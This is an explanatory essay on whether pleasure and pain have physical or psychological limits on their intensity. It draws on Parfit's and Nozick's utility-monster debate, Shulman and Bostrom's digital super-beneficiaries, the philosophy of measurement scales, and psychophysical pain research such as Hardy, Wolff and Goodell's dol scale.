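# Physical and Psychological Limits on the Intensity of Welfare

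## What is meant by the intensity of welfare

Welfare is how well or badly a life, or part of one, goes for the being who lives it. On almost any account, it depends partly on how that being feels, and feelings vary in strength. A kidney stone hurts more than a stubbed toe, for example, and falling in love feels better than a decent lunch. The intensity of an experience is how good or bad it feels at a given moment, regardless of how long it lasts. Whether any mind could feel far better or worse than humans ever do is an open question, and the evidence is spread across psychology, neuroscience, biology and philosophy.

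The question came into moral philosophy through an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more welfare from any sacrifice than the people making it lose. Utilitarians would seem to have to give it everything, including their lives.

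In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked how well off Nozick's utility monster would have to be. If several billion people live on starvation rations while the monster has everything else, a small fraction of its resources would relieve them all. This arrangement can therefore produce the greatest total welfare only if the monster's life is millions of times as good as anyone else's. Parfit asked readers to think of the luckiest person they knew, and then to consider what a life a million times as much worth living would be like. He thought the gap would have to resemble the one between the best human life and the life of a barely conscious creature, such as an oyster. It seemed to him a fair reply to Nozick that we cannot imagine the monster's life "even in the dimmest way".

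Being unable to imagine a life does not show that it is impossible. If oysters are conscious, they presumably cannot imagine a human life, yet human lives exist. But Parfit also called Nozick's monster a "deep impossibility", meaning that it would require a major change in the laws of nature, among which he counted the laws of human nature.

He also granted that an enormous population could take the monster's place, since even if its members' lives were barely worth living, they could contain more happiness in total than ten billion excellent lives. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) replied that population size is only one of several routes to a super-beneficiary, a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They use this term instead of "monster", which they consider offensive. They list nine routes for digital minds, meaning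 conscious minds that run on computers, if such minds are possible. They argue that having so many routes makes it more likely that at least one of them works.

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as much life, which is a powerful argument for giving it to the digital minds in a shortage. People who spend money on animals already face a similar problem. In Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species*, the philosopher Jason Schukraft asks what the worst pain of a honey bee is like. Treating bees better does little good if their worst pain is like a stubbed toe, but it could do an enormous amount if their typical pain is worse than the worst human migraine.

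### Three theories of welfare

What makes one life more intense than another depends on what welfare is. Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three groups. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them, and the good things usually include knowledge, friendship and achievement.

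Each theory of welfare lets welfare grow in a different way, often without stronger feeling. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that prefers that at least fourteen stars exist. Its desire is satisfied without any effort, but that doesn't make its life intense. They also describe a machine that pursues ever more elaborate projects without tiring, which would achieve more than any human but need not feel more.

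Choices alone can't show whether one being's desires are stronger than another's, which makes it hard to measure the intensity of welfare by the strength of desires. An agent's choices determine its utilities (the numbers that represent how much it wants each thing) only up to scale, because doubling every number would leave its choices the same. Choices can still show how strongly an agent wants one thing compared with another.

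Most of the evidence concerns pleasure and pain, partly because they are easier to study in experiments. An experimenter can press a heated plate against a volunteer's arm, ask for a rating and record the brain's response, but there is no comparable procedure for the amount of friendship in a life. This evidence covers the whole of welfare for a hedonist and part of it on the other two theories, because pleasure can be an item on an objective list and nearly everyone wants to be free of pain.

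Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. Pleasure has positive valence and pain has negative valence, and intensity is how far the experience is from neutral. Parfit thought that what pleasures have in common is that the person wants them while having them, and that a pleasure is greater the more the person wants it. He thought it a mistake to look for one sensation that all pleasures share, since quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy do not feel alike.

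How strongly someone prefers a state can differ from how pleasant it feels. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric, though Parfit grants that euphoria is the more pleasant state. People who ask how intense a feeling is usually mean how good or bad it feels. By that measure, Freud chose the worse feeling because he cared about thinking clearly.

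### Intensity and amount

Schukraft takes the value of an experience to be its intensity multiplied by its duration. An hour at intensity 6 then counts for as much as two hours at intensity 3. If the feeling rises and falls, one adds up the moments, and if there are many minds, one adds up the minds:

$$V=\sum_k \int v_k(t)\,dt$$

Here $v_k(t)$ is the intensity of what mind $k$ feels at time $t$, positive for good feelings and negative for bad ones. The formula assumes that intensities are numbers that can be multiplied and added, but it is hard to say what such numbers could mean.

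The total can be arbitrarily large even if every $v_k(t)$ is small. The amount of experience grows when a life lasts longer or when there are more lives, but neither change makes any moment feel stronger. The amount may also grow with the size of a mind or the speed at which it runs.

Arguments about utility monsters often depend implicitly on the amount of welfare in a life rather than its intensity. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell finds it plausible that there is a limit to how well a single life can go, but he sees no such limit on suffering. If a being suffers immensely at every moment, its life can be as bad as one likes, provided it lives long enough. But all the extra badness comes from the length of the life, and the being's agony at any one moment could be a kind that some humans have felt.

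Chappell also doubts that the value of good years simply adds up. A sensible person would choose fifty more good years for certain over a coin toss between a hundred and instant death. Chappell takes this to suggest that the second fifty years are worth less than the first. If he is right, the formula above overstates how much a very long happy life is worth to the person living it.

Knutsson (2017) clearly distinguishes the intensity of welfare from its amount in a reply to a 2012 blog post by Shulman. Shulman had argued that computing hardware designed to maximize pleasure per joule of energy would be about as efficient as hardware designed to maximize pain. Knutsson points out that this is a claim about totals. Suppose a machine produces a thousand hedons, or units of pleasure, every second. It might produce them all in one mind, as a feeling of intensity 1,000, or spread them across a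 thousand minds, each with a feeling of intensity 1. A designer who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer the single mind, so hardware built for the greatest possible pleasure might contain nothing stronger than mild contentment. Pain and pleasure could also require the same energy per unit while pain reached much higher intensities. Knutsson regards it as an open question whether concentrating pleasure or spreading it out would yield the larger total.

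In these terms, Nozick's monster seems to have its hedons stacked, while Parfit's vast population has them side by side. Three of Shulman and Bostrom's nine routes to super-beneficiaries spread hedons out. Digital minds might reproduce quickly, need few resources or run fast, each of which yields more experience from the same resources or in the same time. A fourth route, "hedonic skew", means spending more time at the pleasant end of the existing human scale. Three others concern desires and objective goods, and another, the scale of a mind, might raise intensity or only amount. Only "hedonic range", the possibility of bliss that human brains cannot produce, is directly about felt intensity, and they mark it as more speculative. So their conclusion that super-beneficiaries are feasible could be correct even if nothing ever feels better than the best moments of a human life.

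### Range and resolution

A being's intensity range is the span between the worst and best experiences it can have. Schukraft distinguishes three senses of "can" in this definition.

An individual's realized range runs from the worst experience they have actually had to the best, for example from breaking a femur to the birth of a first child. Their possible range runs from the worst experience they could have to the best. Schukraft's human examples are torture in a prisoner-of-war camp and scoring the winning point in a sports championship, and most people never experience either. The characteristic range falls between these two and covers the experiences that are common for members of a species at some point in its history. For people today, it would include toothache, grief and falling in love. The characteristic range can shift without any change in the brain. For example, having a tooth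 pulled without anaesthetic was once common.

Schukraft uses a hypothetical example to show why the characteristic range matters in practice. In it, pigs and chickens can both reach any intensity from −100 to +100, but pigs commonly range from −90 to +90 and chickens only from −10 to +10. Moving an animal one point outside its characteristic range also costs ten times as much as moving it one point inside. Money would then usually do more for pigs, although both species are capable of the same extremes. The possible range is the one that matters for how intensely a mind could feel, but ordinary life mostly provides evidence about the other two ranges.

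The width of a welfare range also doesn't determine where the range lies. A range from −90 to +10 is as wide as one from −10 to +90, but a creature with the first can suffer much more, and a creature with the second can enjoy much more, so limits on pleasure and limits on pain need separate arguments.

Resolution is how finely a being can distinguish levels of intensity within its range. Researchers often describe it using the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus or feeling that a subject can detect. An animal that could distinguish a hundred grades of pain, all milder than a headache, would have much better resolution but a much narrower range than an animal with only three grades, the highest of which is agony. A being with a larger or more complex brain may well make finer distinctions, but it does not follow that its pains are worse.

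If we measure intensity by counting just-noticeable differences, we risk confusing how finely a being can distinguish its feelings with how strong they are. Knutsson remarks that building a machine to register as many such differences as possible might seem like cheating, because the machine would not seem to suffer especially severely.

### Limits on human brains, evolved brains and physical systems

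Schukraft's possible range leaves open which changes to the individual are allowed. A drug, an electrode or a redesigned brain might each move the ends of the range. People who disagree about whether welfare has a ceiling can easily have different ceilings in mind, and then treat evidence about one as if it settled the question for another.

The first kind of limit is set by human brains as they are, and the evidence for it is the most direct. Volunteers rate painful heat, physiologists measure how fast nerve fibres can fire, and patients, drug users and meditators report states that most people never reach. This work can show roughly where the human range ends, and perhaps why, but not that a different brain would stop at the same place. A ceiling set by the top firing rate of human nerve cells, for example, applies only to beings with cells like those.

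Finding a limit on evolved nervous systems in general is a separate problem that requires comparing species and reasoning about natural selection. In the report for Rethink Priorities, Schukraft notes that the brain circuits behind emotion are much alike across mammals, and takes this as some reason to think that the human range of intensity is roughly similar to that of other mammals. He also argues that very intense feelings can distract an animal enough to lower its chances of surviving and reproducing. If that is what keeps feelings moderate, the limit comes from natural selection, and nervous tissue engineered without regard to reproduction might be capable of more intense feelings.

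The remaining limit would apply to any physical system, including digital minds, so findings about nerve cells or natural selection have little bearing on it. Physics is relevant because it constrains how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can support. So are arguments about what intensity is. If the most extreme feeling possible is one that takes up all of a mind's attention, for example, then no material or amount of power would get a mind beyond it.

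If a human has felt something, an evolved nervous system can produce it and physics permits it, so a single well-documented human extreme is evidence about what is possible at all three levels. A physical maximum would also hold for humans, but a human maximum is very weak evidence of where the physical maximum lies. Parfit's "deep impossibility" obscures this difference because it groups the laws of human nature with the laws of nature, even though a being with another kind of brain could break every law of human nature without breaking any law of physics.

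Physics is only indirectly useful for working out how intense welfare could be. Physicists can estimate how many operations a kilogram of matter could perform in a second, but converting that number into a degree of bliss or agony requires a rule that links computation to felt intensity. Neuroscientists do not yet know how the human brain produces valence, let alone how a different kind of mind would.

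## What it could mean for one feeling to be ten times as intense as another

Rethink Priorities multiplies an experience's intensity by its duration. This makes sense only if the ratios between intensity numbers are meaningful, so that an experience rated 40 is twice as intense as one rated 20. House numbers don't work this way, because they show only the order of the houses.

On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order. Geologists rate the hardness of minerals from 1 to 10 by checking which mineral scratches which, and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. On an interval scale, equal gaps between numbers also stand for equal differences. Going from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large a change as going from 20 °C to 30 °C. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because 0 °C is only the point where water freezes. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50,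 and 68 is not twice 50. A ratio scale has a true zero, where none of the quantity is left. Weight has a true zero, so a 20 kg sack is twice as heavy as a 10 kg sack, whether they are weighed in kilograms or pounds.

| Scale | Changes that leave the information intact | A claim about pain that it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | The burn was worse than the sting |
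| Interval | $v \to av+b$, with $a>0$ | The burn exceeded the sting by more than the sting exceeded the itch |
| Ratio | $v \to av$, with $a>0$ | The burn was ten times as bad as the sting |

The claim that some being has a thousand times human welfare makes sense only on a ratio scale. Suppose a mild pain scores 1 and a severe pain 10, but only the differences between scores are meaningful. We could then add 90 to every score without losing any information, and the severe pain, now at 100 against 91, would be about a tenth worse instead of ten times as bad. Totals over time have the same problem. One hour at intensity 6 equals two hours at intensity 3, but if we add 1 to both intensities, the one hour totals 7 and the two hours total 8.

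The natural zero for feelings is a state that is neither good nor bad. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen gives the example of eating bread, which might be pleasant for four slices, neutral for the next two and unpleasant past the seventh. He finds it unclear how an experience at zero differs from one that isn't on the scale at all, but this hardly matters for adding up welfare, since neither contributes anything. An interval scale, which needs no natural zero, is enough to say that one range of intensity is ten times as wide as another, because the width of a range is a difference.

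Comparing beings requires a shared unit, which is harder to find. If we double every number on one person's scale, the ratios among her own feelings stay the same, but her feelings now seem twice as strong relative to everyone else's.

### Counting noticeable steps

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the just-noticeable difference. He borrowed the idea from Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, who had measured sensations this way. Edgeworth counted each such step equally, whoever felt it and whatever the pleasure.

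Edgeworth called the equality of barely noticeable increases in pleasure "a first principle incapable of proof" and compared it to the rule in probability that cases count as equally likely when we see no relevant difference between them. He still offered an argument for it. Suppose someone prefers one barely noticeable increase to another. Since only pleasure is at stake, the preferred increase must contain more of it. But then it must consist of at least two barely noticeable increases, so it is not a single one.

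Edgeworth admitted that this argument was not a deduction. Its last step wrongly assumes that a person would notice any extra pleasure or pain, wherever it fell on the scale. Someone in agony may miss a change that would be obvious in a mild ache, in which case the smallest noticeable change is larger in agony than in the ache.

Edgeworth held that if one pleasure is $n$ times as many steps above zero as another, it is worth as much as the smaller pleasure felt by $n$ times as many people, or for $n$ times as long. He left open whether it is literally $n$ times as intense. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he modelled each individual as a "quasi-Fechnerian" function that included that individual's capacity for pleasure. He concluded that those with more capacity should get more resources, nearly a century before Nozick described the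 utility monster.

Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that would record the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment, so that the area under the line gave the quantity of happiness. He also noticed that thoughts and feelings might flow faster at some times than at others. If one state is three steps above zero and another is two, but the first flows twice as fast, he would score them six and two. He thought people probably combine intensity and speed in this way without noticing. When comparing intensities, we should keep intensity and speed separate, or a mind will seem to feel more strongly merely because it runs faster.

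Step-counting has a modern version in a thought experiment by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*. Their hypothesis is that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and that people reach such extremes often enough to matter for policy. A critic could reply that the hundredfold span is an artefact of the units, just as a table spans more orders of magnitude in millimetres than in metres while staying the same length. The "integer experience test" is their answer. It assumes that some experiences differ in how pleasant or painful they are, and that nobody can detect infinitely small differences. It goes as follows:

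1. The participant starts in a neutral state, with no pain or a negligible amount.
2. The experimenter adds pain in tiny amounts until the participant reports a difference, however slight. That is one step.
3. The experimenter keeps adding pain and marks another step at each reported difference.
4. The test ends when the participant loses consciousness or stops noticing any difference, no matter how much pain the experimenter adds. The score is the number of steps.

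A separate test for pleasure works the same way, except that it also ends if added pleasure turns into discomfort that the experimenter can't correct. Nobody could run either test in a laboratory. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy ask us to imagine the same participant in two worlds, one where the human capacity for feeling is wide and one where it is narrow. They expect more steps in the wide world, so the participant would feel and report something different there.

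The test does answer the critic on one point, since a change of units doesn't alter how many differences a person can notice. But the expected result follows only if the steps are about the same size in both worlds. Someone with a wide capacity who notices only large differences could report fewer steps than someone with a narrow capacity who notices small ones. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that a person in severe pain may notice an increase only if it is a large enough percentage of the current pain, and that smaller increases may still hurt even though the person is too overwhelmed to be sure of them. If so, the steps get larger as the pain gets worse.

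Knutsson suspects that a machine built to register as many noticeable differences as possible would be cheating. We can roughly picture what a noticeable difference in moderate pain would be for a human volunteer. It is less clear what one would be for a fish, and for purpose-built hardware it depends on what someone decides counts as registering a difference. An engineer could meet many such definitions with a very finely graded sensor and a program that reported each gradation. The count would rise without limit, but we would have no reason to think that anything was in agony.

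The gap between counting and suffering shows up even if both beings certainly feel pain. Suppose that being A has 20 noticeable steps between neutral and its worst pain and being B has 1,000. How bad a being's worst pain is depends on the number of steps, $n$, and on their average size, $\bar{s}$:

$$\text{worst pain} = n \times \bar{s}$$

If a step is the same size in both, B's worst pain is 50 times as bad as A's. If each of B's steps is a fiftieth the size of A's, their worst pains are equally bad, and B only divides the same range more finely. If each of B's steps is a hundredth the size of A's, B's worst pain is half as bad as A's. The integer experience test gives 20 for A and 1,000 for B in all three cases.

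The steps need not be equal even within one being. Suppose each noticeable step makes a pain 10% stronger instead of adding a fixed amount. A's worst pain is then about 6 times as strong as its mildest, and B's worst is about $2\times10^{41}$ times as strong as its mildest. With equal steps, the ratios would be 20 and 1,000. The step counts are the same under both rules, so we can't use them to choose between the rules.

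### Trades against time and risk

Another way to get a unit is to ask what people would give up, as health economists do when they value illnesses. In a time trade-off, they ask, for example, how many years of full health would be as good as ten years with chronic back pain. If a patient answers eight, each year with back pain is worth 0.8 years of full health. In a standard gamble, the patient chooses between living with the condition for certain and a treatment that brings full health with probability $p$ and death otherwise. The value of the condition is the $p$ at which the patient finds the two options equally good. These values go into quality-adjusted life years, which health services use to compare treatments. Zero on this scale is being dead, which may or may not be as good as a neutral feeling.

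Gómez-Emilsson and Percy would like to see similar surveys about feelings. These could ask people how many reasonably pleasant days, scoring 5 to 7 out of 10, they would turn into bland days of 2 or 3 in exchange for one more day as good as their best ever. Someone willing to trade ten would value the best day at ten times the difference between a pleasant day and a bland one. If the 0–10 scale were evenly spaced, the best day would be worth less than three times that difference.

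Trades have an advantage over step-counting because they depend on how much a feeling matters to the person, not on how finely she can tell feelings apart. But they reveal an exchange rate, which depends on more than intensity. Suppose a patient is indifferent between an hour of headache for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of an hour of being burned. If she only wants to minimize her expected pain, the burn must be 1,000 times as intense as the headache. But she would make the same choice if the burn were only 100 times as intense and her fear of extremes made her give it ten times its proper weight.

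Measuring intensity by how people trade it against duration has similar problems. Edgeworth noted that people value a unit of future pleasure less than a present one, and Chappell's person who prefers fifty more good years to a coin toss for a hundred may also value the later years less. Some people might refuse to accept an hour of torture rather than any number of hours of mild headache. Taken literally, their refusal would imply that torture is infinitely more intense than the headache, but it more plausibly reflects how determined they are to avoid torture. Estimating Freud's pain from what he would give to be rid of it would instead produce too low a figure, because he refused painkillers.

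Knutsson quotes Shulman's remark that some people build a moral weighting into their unit of pain or pleasure through the trade-offs they accept. Shulman still thought that choices and judgements, along with facts such as the number of neurons involved, supported his view that pleasure and pain take the same energy per unit. Knutsson doesn't see how they do, since existing data of this kind presumably comes from humans and other animals, whose choices are weak evidence of what hardware designed to produce feelings could do.

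Trade-offs also compare feelings only within one life. Beings A and B can each reveal how many hours of their own mild pain they would accept to avoid an hour of their worst, but neither has felt the other's pains. The results would give each being its own scale but would not show how to convert one scale into the other.

### Asking for the ratio

Researchers could also ask people how many times as bad one pain was as another. People do make such comparisons, and some specialists have built scales on them. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite the KIP scale for cluster headaches and Justin Schmidt's sting index. A 10 on the KIP scale is meant to be ten times as intense as a 5. Schmidt, who rated insect stings from his own experience, suggested that ten honey bee stings equal one harvester ant sting, and ten harvester ant stings equal one bullet ant sting. One point on his scale therefore multiplies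 the pain by 10, while one point on the KIP scale multiplies it by about 1.6.

Schmidt's comparison of ten bee stings to one ant sting measures relative intensity only indirectly. If ten mild stings in a row are as bad as one severe sting, they match it in total, but whether the severe sting is ten times as intense depends on whether pains simply add together.

The best objection to plain ratio judgements is that we can't check them. When people estimate how many times longer one line is than another, we can measure the lines with a ruler, but with pain we have only the estimate, and "ten times worse" may be an emphatic way of saying "much worse". When Gómez-Emilsson and Percy asked people both to score their most extreme experiences out of 10 and to compare them directly, most gave a larger ratio than their own scores implied. The scores may compress differences at the top of the scale,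 or people may exaggerate when they compare. Finding that people repeat their earlier answers wouldn't tell us which.

### Whether pleasure and pain share one dimension

All of these methods assume that feelings vary along a single scale. Parfit denied that pleasures have any distinctive quality in common, and Moen collects similar objections. Fred Feldman contrasted the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with that of a cold beer on a hot day, and Rem Edwards thought that grief is unpleasant in a quite different way from a burn. If pleasures have no quality in common, there may be no quality that one pleasure could have ten times as much of as another.

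Parfit's own answer was that pleasures are united by our wanting them. If he was right, the method of trades, which asks what people would give up for an experience, would come close to measuring its pleasantness directly, although fear of risk and impatience could still distort the answers. But Moen thinks this view gets the explanation backwards. People want pancakes because pancakes taste good, and it would be odd to say that they taste good because people want them. We can also be pleasantly surprised before we have had time to want anything.

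He also rejects a view he finds in Bentham, that each experience comes with a separate feeling of pleasure or pain, as if an inner meter were adding everything up. Someone who jams a finger feels one thing, a pain in the finger, rather than a neutral sensation plus a general drop in mood. Someone who eats chocolate while pinching a finger can also feel pleasure and pain at once, which is hard to explain if there is only one meter.

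Moen defends dimensionalism, the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a dimension along which experiences vary. Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to loudness. A symphony, falling rain and a bird's song sound very different, yet each has a volume, which is not an additional sound. Pleasantness could likewise belong to the taste of ice cream and the excitement of a detective story without being a separate ingredient of either.

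If dimensionalism is right, we can compare very different pleasures in intensity, just as we can compare the loudness of a symphony and a drill, which have little else in common. But dimensionalism does not supply a unit. Moen argues that pleasures and pains are commensurable because a dimension allows for more and less, but more and less give only an order. Pleasure and pain could also share a zero without sharing a unit. We can compare the height of a hill with the depth of a lake because we measure both in metres, but nobody has a unit for feeling that works on both sides of neutral. We could double every number for pain, leave every number for pleasure alone, and still have the same order and the same zero. Knutsson asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, and invents a unit for each, the "fearon" and the "pridon". He argues that the question has no answer until someone explains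 what these units are. Subtracting pain from pleasure requires the same kind of explanation.

### If ratios of feeling mean nothing

Doubts about such ratios are as old as mathematical economics. Although William Stanley Jevons helped invent the theory of marginal utility and was enthusiastic about mathematics, he would "hesitate to say" that people would ever measure feelings directly, as *Economic essays* records. He also thought we can seldom or never say that one pleasure is a multiple of another. Edgeworth replied that people can manage without exact numbers, because it is enough to see that there is more happiness in one place and less in another.

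Jevons's doubt can be read as a doubt about measurement, in which case there may be a true ratio between two pains that nobody knows how to find. This reading fits Rethink Priorities' report that there is as yet no good objective measure of the intensity of valenced experience. Knutsson raises a deeper doubt by asking whether pleasure and pain are quantities that can be added and subtracted at all. If they are not, "ten times as intense" does not describe a real ratio, and no future instrument could measure one.

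Nobody has refuted the deeper doubt that feelings can only be ranked by intensity, with no real ratios between them. The best case against it is that people seem to understand some rough ratios. Most would agree that a broken leg is more than one percent worse than a paper cut. That claim would mean nothing if only the ranking were real, so anyone who accepts it already thinks there is more than a ranking, even if the ratios are vague. The sceptic can answer that such agreement shows only how strongly people would prefer the paper cut.

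If the sceptic is right, we can still ask whether any mind could feel worse than the worst human agony or better than the best human joy, because this requires only that feelings can be ranked across minds. We can also still ask whether there is a worst possible feeling. But there would be no answer to how much worse or better a feeling could get. The life Parfit imagines, millions of times as good as anyone else's, would be incoherent, and so would a calculation of how much pleasure a joule of energy could produce.

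If only the order of intensities is real, some claims that don't mention ratios would fail too. One is the claim that the intensity of people's experiences has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. If intensity scores form a bell curve, replacing each score $x$ with $10^x$ keeps the experiences in the same order but makes the distribution heavy-tailed. Neither set of scores would describe the experiences better than the other. Another is the claim that feelings could intensify without limit. An endless series of worsening pains scored 1, 2, 3 and so on could just as well be scored 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which never reach 1.

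If feelings could only be ranked by intensity, comparisons between totals would be affected most in practice. Someone deciding how many bees in pain matter as much as one person with a migraine needs a ratio, which a ranking can't provide. They could still choose a ratio, but that would be a moral judgement, and no fact about the intensity of the feelings could show it was wrong.

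## How reports of pain and pleasure relate to what is felt

Even if one pain can be ten times as intense as another, researchers have to rely on people's reports to measure it. When a volunteer rates the heat of a plate pressed against her arm, the heat produces a feeling, and she then turns the feeling into a number. Either step can distort the rating, and researchers can't determine from the rating alone which one did.

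People often say that pain is logarithmic. This could mean that each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of pain, or that each doubling of the pain adds one point to the rating. Suppose that a volunteer's rating rises by one point whenever the stimulus doubles. The table shows her pain under each interpretation.

| Strength of stimulus | Her rating | Her pain, if feeling flattens | Her pain, if ratings flatten |
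|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| 128 | 8 | 8 | 128 |
| 256 | 9 | 9 | 256 |
| 512 | 10 | 10 | 512 |

Suppose a person's pain ratings rise from 1 to 10, one point each time a stimulus to the arm doubles in strength. If the ratings are proportional to the pain felt, the strongest stimulus hurts ten times as much as the weakest. Doubling that pain would take a stimulus 1,024 times stronger, which would probably destroy the arm first, so this pain has a practical ceiling even though a logarithm has no upper limit. If pain is instead proportional to the stimulus and only the ratings flatten, the strongest stimulus hurts 512 times as much as the weakest, and the step from 9 to 10 covers more pain than all the steps from 1 to 9 together. Ratings at the top of the scale would then cover a wide range of extreme pain.

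In *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (2024), the philosopher Michael Plant argues that researchers often confuse these two claims. They cite the logarithmic relation between stimulus and feeling as evidence that people compress their feelings when they report them. But ratings support that relation only if people report their feelings evenly, so researchers can't use the relation to show that people compress them. Plant gives an earlier essay by Gómez-Emilsson as one example of this mistake.

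### From stimulus to feeling

In the nineteenth century, Ernst Heinrich Weber observed that the smallest change people notice in a stimulus is a fixed fraction of its strength. If $I$ is the strength and $\Delta I$ the smallest noticeable change, then

$$\frac{\Delta I}{I}=C.$$

With $C=0.03$, a person who can just tell 103 grams from 100 would need 206 grams to notice a difference from 200. Fechner assumed, as Edgeworth did after him, that these steps are equal increases in feeling. Adding up the steps from the weakest stimulus a person can feel, $I_0$, gives the strength of the sensation, $S$:

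$$S=k\ln\frac{I}{I_0}$$

Deriving this law doesn't require ratings, so the law doesn't assume that people report evenly. It does assume that the steps are equal, and counting them can't confirm that.

In the 1950s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to give each sensation a number in proportion to its strength. Their answers fitted a power law better than a logarithm:

$$\psi = kI^{a}$$

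Here $\psi$ is the strength of the sensation. *On scales of sensation* (Marks, 1974), a review of such work, reported average exponents $a$ ranging from one-third for brightness to more than three for electric shocks to the fingers. At these values, doubling the strength of a light makes it look about 26% brighter, while doubling the strength of a shock makes it feel more than eight times as intense. Because brightness grows more slowly as the stimulus gets stronger and the sensation of shock grows faster, no single law leads to a ceiling for every sense.

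The exponents depend partly on how the experimenter measures them. Marks noted that they are usually larger when the range of stimuli is smaller, and that they can differ between individuals by a factor of two. Experimenters can't safely use a wide range of shocks, so the narrow range may account for some of the steepness of the curve for shock.

Stevens's exponents also combine the two steps. If feeling grows as the stimulus to the power $p$, and reports grow as feeling to the power $q$, the experimenter observes an exponent of $p\times q$. An observed exponent of 0.5 could mean that feeling grows with the square root of the stimulus and people report it in proportion ($p=0.5$, $q=1$), or that feeling grows in proportion to the stimulus and reports grow with the square root of feeling ($p=1$, $q=0.5$).

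Experiments on loudness show that the way people turn sensations into numbers affects their reports. When listeners judged how many times louder one sound was than another, the median exponent was 0.54. When they judged the differences between sounds, for example by rating them from 1 to 7 in equal steps, it was 0.27. Marks thought that hearing stayed the same under both procedures, so he concluded that people sometimes use numbers unevenly.

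He proposed that people judge the strength of a sensation on one scale and the difference between sensations on another. A listener might rate the loudness of three sounds as 1, 2 and 3, yet deny that the two gaps are equal, because the second sound seems closer to the third than to the first. Scores out of 10 resemble judgements of difference, while judging how many times worse one pain is than another means estimating a ratio. This could explain part of the mismatch that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy found between people's scores and their direct comparisons.

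Some flattening happens before anyone reports a feeling. Marks cites recordings from the eyes of horseshoe crabs, in which light-sensitive cells responded in proportion to weak light but not to strong light. Human pain nerves also have limits, but pain might still intensify after a single nerve reaches its limit.

### A pain scale built from burns

Hardy, Wolff and Goodell (1947), in *Studies on Pain*, used Weber's and Fechner's approach to measure pain, with themselves as the subjects. They blackened a patch of the subject's forehead with India ink and heated it with a 500-watt lamp for three seconds. After a standard exposure, the subject felt three test exposures and said whether each hurt more than the standard, less, or the same. A difference counted as noticeable if the subject recognised it in two trials out of three. They used the forearm for the strongest stimuli because blisters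 were easier to look after there.

Subjects began to feel pain when the heat reached about 220 millicalories per second per square centimetre of skin. Up to about 320, the smallest change they could notice stayed at roughly 3%, as Weber's law predicts. Beyond that, it grew quickly, reaching 13% at 480. They could barely tell 480 from 680, and above 680 more heat caused no noticeable increase in pain.

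Hardy and colleagues counted 21 noticeable steps between the first pain and this "ceiling" pain. They named two steps a "dol", which put the ceiling at 10.5 dols. If a 3% increase in heat had been noticeable all the way to 680, there would have been about 38 steps, so if the steps are equal, pain from heat flattens sooner than Fechner's logarithm predicts. The ceiling took only about three times as much heat as the first pain, whereas they cited a ten-billionfold range for vision, with about 570 noticeable steps.

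The evidence for the ceiling is weak. Three of five subjects found 680 more painful than 480, and the other two could not tell them apart. The paper mentions only one subject who found 680 and 1,100 indistinguishable. The heat also damaged the skin, causing blisters at 500 to 700 and killing tissue at about 1,000. The strongest stimuli added a deep ache to the burning, and Hardy and colleagues suspected that the heat had disabled most of the nerve endings near the surface.

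The researchers called the ceiling the maximum possible pain, but they had found only the maximum for a small patch of skin heated for three seconds. If the nerve endings that detect heat have been destroyed, more heat can't make them signal more pain. A larger burn or a kidney stone might still hurt more.

Hardy, Wolff and Goodell (1948), in another paper titled *Studies on Pain*, then tested whether the noticeable steps in pain were equal. They gave each subject a standard pain of eight dols, followed by pains of one to eight dols in random order, and the subject reported each as a fraction of the standard. The average reports of the three researchers, who were experienced subjects, matched the dol scale exactly, and those of 70 medical students were generally within one dol of it. They concluded that a four-dol pain is twice as intense as a two-dol pain. They pointed out that loudness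 doesn't work this way, because a noticeable step is larger for loud sounds than for quiet ones.

The agreement between the two methods is better evidence for equal steps than counting alone. But the three authors knew the scale they were testing, and the comparison assumes that people report fractions accurately. If each step made the pain 10% stronger and people reported the logarithm of their pain, the two methods would agree just as well.

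The physician H. K. Beecher soon opposed the scale and, by one account, discredited it within a few years. *Discrediting the "Discrediting" of Psychophysics* (Nizami and Barnes, 2022) disputes that account.

### The top of a 0–10 scale

Today a patient is more likely to be asked to rate their pain from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst possible pain). On a visual analogue scale, the patient marks a point along a line instead. According to Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, a 2019 review by the Faculty of Pain Medicine preferred the 0–10 scale to both the line and five verbal categories.

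Both kinds of scale depend on what the patient takes the top of the scale to mean. Suppose two patients use the scale evenly and both rate their pain at 8, but the worst pain the first can imagine is twice as intense as the worst the second can imagine. The first patient's 8 is then twice as intense as the second's. Someone who has had much worse pain might give a broken wrist a lower number than someone who hasn't, even if the injury hurts both equally.

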